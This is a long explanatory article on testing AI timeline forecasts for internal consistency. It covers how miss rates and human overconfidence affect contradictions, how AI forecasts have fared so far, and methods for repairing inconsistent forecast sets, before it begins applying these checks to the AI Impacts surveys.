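The network treats every bound as certain, but forecasters who give a range usually mean an 80% or 90% range. The true date has a 20% chance of lying outside an 80% range, normally 10% at each end. The chance that the true date lies beyond a particular bound is that bound's miss rate, which is zero only for logical bounds.

Suppose each of the seven bounds in the invented example has a miss rate of 10%. A contradiction can still prove that the forecaster has made a mistake, but whether it does depends on how many bounds are on the negative cycle.

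### When a contradiction proves a mistake

The bounds on a negative cycle can't all hold, so in every possible future at least one of them is false. If you add up their miss rates, you count every future at least once, so the total must be at least 1:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k ≥ 1,

where p₁ to p_k are the miss rates of the k bounds on the cycle. (Mathematicians call the general inequality behind this the union bound.) If one source states all these bounds and its miss rates add up to less than 1, no joint distribution could produce them, and the source is incoherent.

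With the original deadline of 2.5 for wide deployment (D), the negative cycle has four bounds. If each has a 10% miss rate, the rates add up to 0.4. The forecaster is therefore incoherent, because the total must be at least 1, an average miss rate of at least 25%.

On a cycle of ten such bounds, the miss rates add up to 1 and the contradiction proves nothing, because the forecaster may expect one of the ten to fail without knowing which. 90% ranges normally leave 5% at each end, so it takes twenty bounds for the miss rates to add up to 1. Logical constraints on the cycle add nothing to this total, however many there are.

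Under this rule, a forecaster whose dates clash by three weeks is as incoherent as one whose dates clash by ten years, though the smaller clash will be easier to fix.

The rule is also exact for a single cycle. If the miss rates add up to at least 1, a suitable joint distribution exists, because any one bound can be false while all the others hold, so you can divide the possible futures among the bounds to match their miss rates. Several overlapping cycles can impose a stricter condition. Suppose any two of three bounds contradict each other, and each has a miss rate of 50%. Every pair passes because its miss rates add up to 1. But at least two of the three bounds must be false in every future, so the three miss rates must add up to at least 2, and they add up to only 1.5. A complete test uses linear programming, with the probability of each possible combination of true and false bounds as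 an unknown.

If the bounds come from different people, a total below 1 means only that a reader can't accept all of them at the stated miss rates.

### What narrowing costs

A narrowed bound is the length of a path, and it holds whenever all the bounds on that path hold. By the same inequality, it holds with probability at least

1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k).

With the deadline for D at 3.5, the narrowed dates for the training run (C), the system with better algorithms (A) and wide deployment have these guarantees:

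| Narrowed bound | Stated bounds it uses | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| C not before 1 | 1 | 90% |
| C not after 1.5 | 3 | 70% |
| A not before 2 | 2 | 80% |
| A not after 2.5 | 2 | 80% |
| D not before 3 | 3 | 70% |
| D not after 3.5 | 1 | 90% |

Both ends of a range have to hold, so the range of 3 to 3.5 for D depends on four bounds, and its probability of holding is only guaranteed to be at least 60%. The ranges for C and A depend on the same four bounds, so the same guarantee applies to all three ranges holding together.

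The forecaster's own range for C was 1 to 2, with a probability of 80%. Narrowing it to 1 to 1.5 halves its width but lowers the guaranteed probability by 20 percentage points. A reader who sees only the narrowed range could easily think the forecast had become more precise without becoming less reliable.

These figures are minimums. If the run finishes a month early but adoption takes two years, D still comes after 3 even though one of the three bounds has failed.

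This is another reason to keep redundant bounds. The forecaster is 90% sure of "C not after 2", while the narrowed date of 1.5 is guaranteed a probability of only 70%. It is best to report both dates with their probabilities.

### Why you can't just multiply the probabilities

If the bounds were independent, you could multiply their probabilities. "D not before 3" would then hold with a probability of at least 0.9³, or 73%, and the range of 3 to 3.5 with at least 0.9⁴, or 66%. These are only slightly higher than the guarantees of 70% and 60%, but the difference grows with the number of bounds. For ten bounds that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying gives 35%, while the guarantee is zero.

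The bounds on a negative cycle can't be independent unless one of them is certain to fail. Multiplying their probabilities would give a 66% chance that all four bounds in the original contradiction hold, but the real chance is zero. So you can't test for incoherence by assuming independence.

Errors in AI forecasts also share causes. If AI systems speed up research more than the forecaster expects, the training run may come early and the better algorithms may follow it sooner. Both minimums then fail in the same futures, so the chance that at least one fails is smaller than if they were independent. If all four bounds behind the range for D failed in exactly the same futures, the range would hold with a probability of at least 90%.

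A shared cause can also work the other way. Suppose the pace at which researchers improve algorithms doesn't depend on the training run. An early run then lengthens the gap between C and A, so the bound on C and the minimum gap tend to fail in different futures. This brings the probability closer to the guarantee of 60%. If you don't know how the causes interact, you can rely only on the guarantee.

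### How often stated ranges miss

All this assumes that a bound with a stated miss rate of 10% really fails 10% of the time. Psychologists have tested such claims since the 1960s and found that people's ranges are mostly much too narrow. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overprecision, or excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs.

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, online edition 2013) describes a classic experiment from 1969. Students, mostly from Harvard Business School, estimated unknown quantities by giving a median, the two quartiles and two extreme values, usually the 1% and 99% quantiles, for each. Half of the true values should have fallen between the quartiles, but only about a third did. In two of the groups, 39% fell outside the extreme values, instead of the expected 2%. Some students instead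 gave values they would find "astonishingly" low or high, and 38% of the true values fell outside those.

The students then saw their results, were asked to spread out their extreme values, and estimated ten new quantities. This time 23% fell outside, a large improvement but still more than ten times the stated rate.

Expertise doesn't make the ranges reliable. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and University of California San Diego students about both the industry and the university. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but the ranges were also narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

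Professional forecasters do no better when they predict the economy. Moore's *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* describes a study of chief financial officers whose 80% ranges for stock market returns contained the actual return less than a third of the time. A later study examined 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economic predictions since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident and were right 23% of the time. Even those who were 100% confident were right only two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024).

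The way someone asks for a range affects how often it misses. A post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote cites a study that obtained 80% ranges either with one question or by asking for each limit separately. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a third method, in which experts give a realistic lower limit, upper limit and best guess, and only then rate their confidence in the range. If the misses divide evenly between the two ends, the results imply these miss rates per bound:

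| Ranges | Stated hit rate | Actual hit rate | Stated miss rate per bound | Actual miss rate per bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, before feedback | 98% | 61% | 1% | 20% |
| Students, after feedback | 98% | 77% | 1% | 12% |
| Typical 90% ranges, according to McKenzie and colleagues | 90% | about 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Chief financial officers | 80% | under 33% | 10% | over 33% |
| Both limits in one question | 80% | 39% | 10% | 31% |
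| Each limit separately | 80% | 57% | 10% | 22% |
| Limits first, confidence afterwards | 80% | 68% | 10% | 16% |

For a network of forecasts, it therefore makes sense to ask about each bound separately. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman also found that people were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges. "Will the system exist by the end of 2028, and how sure are you?" is probably a better question than "What is your 80% range?".

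Soll and Klayman found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. This may be partly because people describe how much a quantity varies but leave out how little they know about it. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023), Soll, Palley and colleagues asked people about quantities such as commuting times, house prices and temperatures. The estimated distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, but they should have been wider because the participants didn't know exactly where the real distributions lay. The participants were aware of this uncertainty but didn't know how to include it in their estimates.

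Someone who extrapolates a trend in AI could make the same mistake by giving a range that covers the usual fluctuations around a growth rate but not the possibility that the rate itself will change.

### The example with a miss rate of 25%

Suppose a reader looks at this evidence and decides that each bound in the invented example really has a miss rate of 25%, as for typical 90% ranges. The miss rates of the four bounds in the original contradiction then add up to exactly 1. The reader can believe that these four futures are equally likely:

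| Future | C | A | D | Bound that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | C no earlier than 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | A at least 1 year after C |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | D at least 1 year after A |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | D no later than 2.5 |

Each bound fails in one future out of four, as the reader expected. The forecaster is still incoherent because the stated miss rate was 10%, but the contradiction is no longer evidence about the world, so it doesn't count against wide deployment by mid-2029.

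The narrowed ranges are also less reliable. With the deadline at 3.5, the probability of "D not before 3" is now guaranteed to be at least 25%, and the range of 3 to 3.5 has no guaranteed minimum above zero. Even if the bounds were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give only 42% for the first and 32% for the second.

### How AI forecasts have done so far

Most of the experiments above involved general knowledge or economics. The record of AI forecasts themselves would be better evidence, but it is short. In 2022, 169 superforecasters (people with excellent results in earlier forecasting tournaments) and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers.

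Four of the results concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups had given them low probabilities:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

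If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four happened. But they all depend on how fast language models improved, so they may amount to a single surprise. Even then, the superforecasters' probability for all four together can't have been higher than 2.3%, their figure for the Olympiad, so the combined outcome was still very unlikely by their forecasts.

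Experts and the other group were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extrapolates the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extrapolation.

A newer panel also seems to have expected slower progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how long the time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model, with more than seven months left in the year.

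Half of all results should beat their median forecasts, so one that does isn't a failure. It becomes a problem when nearly all results land on the same side. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

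Todd himself predicted faster progress than most forecasters. In August 2025, he predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, he counts three as within his ranges and two as much too slow. Two of those three are for the end of 2026, so the results could still fall outside his ranges.

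AI researchers may have made the largest error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claims to have solved one in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated the proof yet, and Todd says that could take several years.

Leaders of AI companies mostly made the opposite mistake, though a smaller one. According to Todd, if you had assumed that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months, you would have done quite well.

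Todd is scoring his own forecasts, over a single period of unusually fast progress. Still, his explanation is a good example of a shared cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, many of his forecasts turned out too slow for the same reason.

### Ranges that are too narrow and forecasts that are too slow

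A range can miss because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were far too confident, but Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports little evidence of optimistic bias. The natural correction for such forecasters is to widen their ranges. If forecast dates keep turning out too late, as many have for AI, the ranges also need to move earlier.

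The difference matters in a network because the bounds at the two ends are no longer equally reliable. Suppose progress tends to be faster than the forecaster expects, so the three minimums behind "D not before 3" each have a true miss rate of 30%, while the deadline keeps its miss rate of 10%. The four miss rates still add up to 1, as they did at 25% each. But the guaranteed probability of "D not before 3" is now only 10%, compared with 25% before, while that of "D not after 3.5" is 90%, compared with 75%.

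Moving every date earlier would be a mistake, though. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy also don't show the same error as forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right. So in the invented example, the evidence for moving A earlier is stronger than the evidence for moving D earlier.

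### Correcting ranges from a track record

You can correct for overconfidence (forecasters call this recalibration) by raising the miss rates and keeping the bounds, as above, or by widening the bounds until the stated miss rates are right.

*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) explains how to widen a range. Suppose your 50% ranges contain the truth only 33% of the time, as in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment. In a normal distribution, the middle 33% extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the mean, and the middle 50% extends 0.67. So you make the range about 1.56 times as wide (0.67/0.43). If the quantity has to be positive, you widen the range of its logarithm instead.

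Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert on the panel puts it at 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. If these experts are as overconfident as Alpert and Raiffa's students, and you apply the factor to the logarithm of the waiting time from the survey, the 50% range becomes roughly 2035 to 2077. Widening the range leaves the median at 2050, so it doesn't correct the forecast if the panel has underestimated the pace of progress.

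For an 80% range that contains the outcome only 50% of the time, the factor is 1.9. In the invented example, this widens the range for C from 1–2 to 0.55–2.45. When the gaps are widened on a logarithmic scale, the minimum gap falls from 1 year to 0.72 years between C and A, and to 0.61 years between A and D. Wide deployment could then come as early as 1.88 (November 2028), so even the original deadline of mid-2029 no longer contradicts the other bounds.

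Recalibration needs a track record, however, and few people have one for long-range AI forecasts. Todd's provisional result of three hits out of five is statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Ten hits out of twenty would show that someone's 80% ranges are too narrow, but only if the twenty results were independent. If twenty AI benchmarks all rise together, their results may provide little more evidence than a single result would.

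A forecaster's record on short-range questions may not be a good substitute for a record on long-range ones. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compared economists' stated uncertainty with their errors from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, so the ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ranges were slightly too wide. A correction based on those shorter forecasts would therefore have narrowed the ranges for the longer ones, which were already too narrow. The estimates for the longer forecasts are rather imprecise, especially for inflation.

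Short-range accuracy in the tournament didn't show whose long-range views to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. The next group of questions won't have answers until 2030.

The tournament's dates for advanced AI will take even longer to check. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for all experts. The superforecasters thus saw only a 5% chance of advanced AI before 2035. Hadshar considers this milestone easier than Metaculus's "general AI", which Metaculus users now expect in late 2030. If they are right, the milestone will arrive before the superforecasters' 85-year range even begins. But this only compares one forecast with another, and the range can't be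 judged wrong until there is an actual result.

Even with a good record, the normal distribution may give the wrong correction for extreme values. If widening by a factor of 1.56 were right for all of Alpert and Raiffa's ranges, about 14% of the true values should have fallen outside the students' 98% ranges, but 39% did. So a factor that corrects the quartiles can leave the outer bounds, which people usually put in a network, much too narrow.

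A forecaster who knows about overconfidence may already have widened the range, and a second correction would make it too wide. For this reason, the post on 50% ranges suggests starting with your first, uncorrected range. It also quotes a sceptical reply from Jon Baron, who considers the problem psychological and thinks no mathematical method will fix it consistently. You often can't tell whether a published forecast already includes a correction, so I would run the check with both the stated and the higher miss rates and rely only on contradictions that appear with both.

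### Probabilistic temporal networks

Researchers in automated planning have developed probabilistic temporal networks for uncertain durations. In these networks, some or all of the gaps have a probability distribution instead of a fixed range, and a program estimates the probability that all the constraints will hold. If you have a joint distribution for a set of AI milestones, you can similarly draw many sets of dates at random and count how often each bound holds. This gives more precise probabilities than adding up miss rates. But many of the standard methods assume that durations are independent, and the result is only as accurate as the distributions you use.

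Much of this research is about whether a network is "controllable", meaning that someone who chooses the times of certain events can satisfy every constraint however long the uncertain steps take. Suppose a company in the invented example decides when to release system A, at 2 or later, and adoption then takes between one and three years. The company can't guarantee wide deployment by 3.5, because adoption might last until 5 even if it releases A at 2. The network isn't controllable, but it is consistent, since adoption could also take a year and a half. Schedulers need controllability because their plans have to work in every case, but a forecaster doesn't choose any of the dates, so a forecast can be coherent even if nobody could guarantee that it will come true.

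## Repairing a contradictory set of forecasts

Once you have found a negative cycle, it is tempting to change one of its numbers until the check passes. I would leave that until last, because many clashes have a simpler cause. Looking only at the statements on the cycle, work in this order:

1. Check that you copied each statement correctly.
2. Check that all the statements define each milestone in the same way.
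3. Check whether the statements come from one source or several.
4. Only then change numbers.

In the invented example, the forecaster expects wide deployment (D) by mid-2029, but the earliest date for the training run (C) and the minimum gaps before and after the better system (A) put it at least half a year later. The mid-2029 deadline could be a copying error. The forecaster may have written "by 2029", which you recorded as the middle of the year, as the AI Futures Project does with bare years. If the forecaster meant the end of 2029, the deadline is 3 instead of 2.5, and the contradiction disappears. Other easy mistakes are entering "at least" as "at most" and misreading the unit of a growth rate.

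The next step is to check the definitions. If the forecaster's deadline was for half of all large companies to *buy* such a system rather than use it daily, it belongs to a different milestone, which can come earlier and needs its own point in the graph. The forum post about the Metaculus medians had a similar problem, because the question about the gap ends at superintelligence, not general AI.

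If the statements come from several people, they can conflict without anyone having made a mistake. You then keep a separate network for each person, with the logical constraints in all of them, and report the disagreement. Suppose Ann gave the three "not before" and "at least" statements and Ben gave the deadline. In Ann's network, wide deployment comes in 2030 or later, and in Ben's it comes by mid-2029. A reader learns more from those two dates than from a compromise in autumn 2029, which both Ann and Ben have ruled out. It also helps to ask each person for the statements they left out, since Ben may expect companies to adopt the system faster than Ann does. Forecasts that one person made at different times need separate networks too.

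The two remaining reasons to change the numbers are that one source stands by all the contradictory statements and that someone needs a single set of dates, for example for planning.

### The smallest change that works

A natural repair is to change the stated bounds as little as possible. You let each bound slip by an amount s_ij, which is zero or more, and replace each constraint with

T_j − T_i ≤ c_ij + s_ij.

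Then you look for the dates and slips that minimise the total cost

Σ w_ij s_ij,

where the weight w_ij is higher for bounds you trust more. Logical constraints get no slip at all. Everything here is linear, so linear programming finds the answer, and the example is small enough for the solver in a spreadsheet.

To set the weights, you need a typical error (standard deviation) for each bound, based on a track record or judgement. Suppose it is three months for the date of the training run, six months for each of the two minimum gaps, and a year for the deadline, which the forecaster never explained. Dividing 1 by each error in years gives weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1.

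The slips on the cycle must total half a year. Putting all of it on the deadline gives a weighted sum of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and any other choice gives a larger sum. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore moves the deadline from 2.5 to 3 and leaves the other bounds unchanged.

You can also minimise the weighted squares, Σ s²/σ², where s is a bound's slip and σ is its typical error. The further a bound has already moved, the more another day of slip adds to this sum, so the minimum spreads the slip across all the bounds. At the minimum, another day adds the same amount on every bound, so s/σ² is the same for all of them and each bound's slip is proportional to its variance, σ². The variances are 0.0625 for the training run, 0.25 for each minimum gap and 1 for the deadline, so the training run takes 4% of the half-year, each minimum gap takes 16%, and the deadline takes 64%.

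A third rule minimises the largest slip, measured in typical errors. *Deriving Priorities From Inconsistent PCM using the Network Algorithms* (Anholcer and Fülöp, 2015) uses a similar rule for pairwise comparisons, in which people say how many times better one option is than another. Taking logarithms turns those ratios into differences, so shortest-path methods apply. One of the paper's algorithms starts with no permitted error, finds a negative cycle, raises the permitted error until that cycle has length zero, and checks again. With a single cycle of dates, you divide the clash by the sum of the typical errors, which gives 0.5/2.25, or 0.22 typical errors for each bound.

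All the figures in this table are in years:

| Bound | Typical error | Slip, weighted sum | Slip, weighted squares | Slip, smallest maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C no earlier than 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| A at least 1 year after C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| D at least 1 year after A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| D no later than 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The weighted sum changes few statements, so the repair is easy to explain and for a forecaster to accept or reject. It suits a set of forecasts in which most statements are sound and one is badly off. But the result can depend on tiny differences in trust. If the deadline and one of the minimum gaps had almost equal weights, a slight change to either weight could move the whole half-year adjustment from one to the other.

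Weighted squares avoid such jumps and always give a single set of slips. They suit a forecaster who is slightly wrong about everything. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, note that least squares gives the most likely coherent values if the stated values are the true ones plus random noise. They are writing about probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to dates with normally distributed errors. But if one statement is badly wrong, the sound ones have to move as well.

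All of these rules make the repaired dates look far too precise. A smallest repair stops as soon as the cycle's length reaches zero, which fixes every date on the cycle (at 1, 2 and 3 after the weighted-sum repair). Nobody knows these dates to the day, so narrowing a repaired network produces ranges that mean very little.

When several cycles overlap, the best repair doesn't always put the whole change on the least trusted bound. Suppose the forecaster also says that A comes no later than 1.8, with a typical error of six months, which gives this bound a weight of 2. This creates the second clash described earlier, of 0.2 years. Moving each deadline separately would give a weighted total change of 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. Shortening the minimum gap between C and A by 0.2 years removes the second clash and reduces the first, so the deadline for D has to move by only 0.3 years and the weighted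 total falls to 0.7.

### Letting the forecaster choose

Researchers in automated planning face a similar problem when someone wants to do more than the schedule allows. In *Continuously Relaxing Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems through Generalized Conflict Learning and Resolution* (2013), Yu and Williams present an algorithm that lists possible repairs, starting with the best. It finds a set of conflicting constraints, works out how to loosen them, and uses each conflict to avoid other repairs that would fail for the same reason.

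*Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* (Yu, Williams and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of this work, gives the example of Rich, an ocean scientist who has an underwater vehicle for three hours and wants to survey two sites, which would take longer than that. The program first suggests cutting one survey from 45 to 39 minutes and keeping the vehicle for five extra minutes. If Rich refuses to keep the vehicle longer, the program suggests a different second site and slightly shorter surveys at both. He then insists on at least 44 minutes at the first site, and the program gives him a third plan.

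The penalties in this example combine the two rules above. Each minute cut from the first survey adds a penalty of 1, while keeping the vehicle x minutes too long adds 0.1x². Extending the vehicle's use adds little at first, but at five minutes the next minute adds as much as cutting a minute from the survey, so the extension stops there.

The same kind of dialogue would work well for forecasts. If the forecaster refuses to move the mid-2029 deadline, you hold it constant and run the repair again. The smallest repair is then to shorten one of the minimum gaps from a year to six months. Both gaps have the same weight, so the forecaster has to say whether better algorithms or wider adoption is more likely to come quickly. That answer is probably more useful than the repaired dates.

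### Removing statements

You can also remove as few statements as possible to make the rest consistent. According to Yu and colleagues, most earlier work on over-constrained schedules dropped constraints instead of loosening them.

In the example, removing any one of the four bounds on the cycle is enough, so the rule doesn't determine which one to remove. The rule narrows the choice further when cycles overlap. With the extra deadline of 1.8 for A, removing "C no earlier than 1" or "A at least 1 year after C" resolves both clashes, while removing any other bound resolves at most one.

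Removing a number discards more information than necessary. Without its deadline, wide deployment could come as late as early 2034, whereas the weighted sum only moves the deadline by six months. Removal also treats a three-week conflict the same as a ten-year one. I would use it only when a number carries no information, for example because the source misprinted it and nobody can recover the original.

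Finding the fewest statements to remove is NP-hard in general, because when every arrow has length −1, every cycle is negative and the task becomes the "minimum feedback arc set" problem. For a table of forecasts, though, you can try every choice. A hundred statements have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each pair or triple takes one run of the check.

### Many ranges for one milestone

When many people give a range for the same milestone, you can keep the dates that most of the ranges include. Keith Marzullo devised a method for this in the 1980s so that computers could tell the time from several unreliable clocks. The Network Time Protocol, which sets the time on computers across the internet, uses a refined version.

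Suppose five forecasters give these ranges for system A, with every year meaning 1 January:

| Forecaster | Not before | Not after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 3 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 4 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 5 | 2027 | 2029 |

You sort all ten dates and go through them in order, adding one to a count when a range begins and subtracting one when a range ends. The count is highest between 2032 and 2033, which lies in four of the five ranges.

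*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) applies the idea to instruments such as thermometers and explicitly assumes that at most f of the n ranges are wrong. The true value then lies in at least n − f of them, so you keep everything from the first to the last date that lies in at least n − f ranges. With f = 1, this gives 2032 to 2033 again, and with f = 2, it gives 2032 to 2035.

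The result for f = 1 is narrower than any forecaster's range, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that four of the five are right. People's 80% ranges often contain the truth only about half the time, so two or three wrong ranges out of five would be normal. Rushby (2002) explains in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* that if at least half the ranges may be wrong, the result can't be narrower than the narrowest of them and may be wider than all of them.

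Rushby also describes how a small change in one range can change the result a lot. Suppose forecaster 5 had instead given a range from 2035 to 2038. With f = 1, the date 2035 would then lie in four ranges, and the result would be 2032 to 2035. If forecaster 5's range started one day later, the result would shrink to 2032 to 2033. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids this by taking the (f + 1)th latest "not before" date and the (f + 1)th earliest "not after" date. For f = 1, it gives 2032 to 2035 in both cases.

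Marzullo's method does not use the gaps between milestones. You can enter its result in a network as a range for A, as long as you record the value of f you assumed.

### The nearest coherent probabilities

The smallest-change repair for probabilities replaces the stated set with the closest coherent set. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed this as the "coherent approximation principle", using the sum of squared changes as the distance.

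Suppose the forecaster in the invented example gives a 90% chance of wide deployment by 5.2 and an 84% chance that the system exists by 4.2. As before, the second probability has to be at least as high as the first, because deployment by 5.2 requires the system to exist by 4.2. If a is the repaired probability for the system and d the one for deployment, you minimise

(a − 0.84)² + (d − 0.90)², with d ≤ a.

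The answer is 87% for both. If you trust the forecast for the system three times as much, you multiply its square by 3 and get 85.5% for both.

A full timeline has many such pairs, since you can compare the two milestones at every date. Predd and colleagues repair one small group of related forecasts at a time and cycle through the groups repeatedly. They repaired 1,598 forecasts about share prices in about ten seconds, while an earlier method took hours. The process settles on numbers that are coherent within every group, but these may not be the closest such numbers to the original forecasts, and sometimes a conflict between groups remains. They prove that no round increases the forecasts' squared error, whichever events occur.

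The method also works for forecasts from several people, even if some of them skip questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), by Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor, covers this case. Plain averages can be incoherent when people answer different questions, as with Ann and Ben in the section on probabilities. Instead, you pool all the answers and look for the nearest coherent set.

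But choosing the "nearest" forecasts can favor people who give more answers. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) has an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Amira gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito gives the first two 20% and 60% and doesn't mention the third, although his numbers imply 20%. The method gives the third outcome 12.5%, which is closer to Amira's view than to Benito's. It would have given 15%, halfway between them, if Benito had stated his 20%. Dividing each person's total distance by the number of answers they gave only raises the 12.5% to 13.3%.

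The repaired forecast also depends on how you measure distance. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two influenza experts who each contradict themselves. One gives a 50% chance that the next pandemic comes in 2019 and a 10% chance that it doesn't; the other gives 20% and 60%. The coherent probability nearest to the two experts' forecasts taken together is 50% if you use squared distance, but about 56% if you use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure.

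You can also weight the forecasters by credibility, as *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* proposes. This requires some evidence of who is credible, and there is very little for long-range AI forecasts.

### What a repair can hide

A repair returns consistent dates whatever the inputs are. Suppose someone types the deadline for wide deployment as 0.25 instead of 2.5, which puts it in spring 2027. The weighted-sum repair still returns 1, 2 and 3 for the three milestones, as before. The only sign of the error is the size of the slip, which is 2.75 years instead of half a year.

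More seriously, a repair can move a correct outlier towards an error that the other statements share. Suppose AI progress is faster than the forecaster expects, so that all three "not before" and "at least" bounds are too late or too long, and wide deployment comes in spring 2029. The deadline is then the only correct statement on the cycle, but the weighted-sum repair changes that statement and no other. Marzullo's method can fail in the same way. If system A arrives in 2028, only forecaster 5 was right, but the method discards that forecast because the other four agree with each other.

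This could easily happen with AI forecasts, because forecasters often use the same data and make the same mistakes. Anyone who firmly predicted AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been an outlier among the superforecasters of 2022, and a repair would have pulled their forecast towards the majority.

No choice of weights removes this danger, since the weights are judgements too. What you can do is let readers see how much the repair has changed. I would always publish:

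- the clash, with the statements on the cycle and its length
- the size of the repair, as the slip on each bound
- the resulting dates under at least two weightings

In the example's second weighting, a reader trusts the deadline more than the minimum gap between the system and its wide deployment. The typical error is now six months for the deadline and a year for the gap.

| Least trusted bound | Rule | C | A | D |
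|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for D | Weighted sum | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Deadline for D | Weighted squares | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2.82 |
| Gap from A to D | Weighted sum | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Gap from A to D | Weighted squares | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2.58 |

The date of the training run differs by about a week across the four repairs, and the date of the system by about five weeks. But the date of wide deployment ranges from mid-2029 to the start of 2030, depending on whether you trust the deadline or the adoption gap. Someone who needs that date should learn more about how quickly companies adopt such systems before relying on any of the four rows.

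## Testing published AI timelines

Only one of the three sets of published dates tested here contradicts itself. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers expect the automation of all occupations decades after machines can do every task better and more cheaply, although the definitions require the opposite order. The dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are consistent, but the AGI date is easy to misread, and another implies a sudden slowdown. Recent statements from OpenAI conflict only if you add a definition of AGI that OpenAI may not share.

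### AI Impacts: all tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It took the newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for 2022 and 2023 below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the newest ones from Portfolio (2026):

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
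|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2116 (median answer) | not comparable |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The occupations date for 2016 comes from the median answer of 100 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The other dates come from fitting a curve to each response and averaging the curves, so the difference between the occupations date and any of the others would mix two methods.

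In the tasks question, AI Impacts asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the occupations question, it asked when, "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply than people. It told respondents to both questions to ignore any advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

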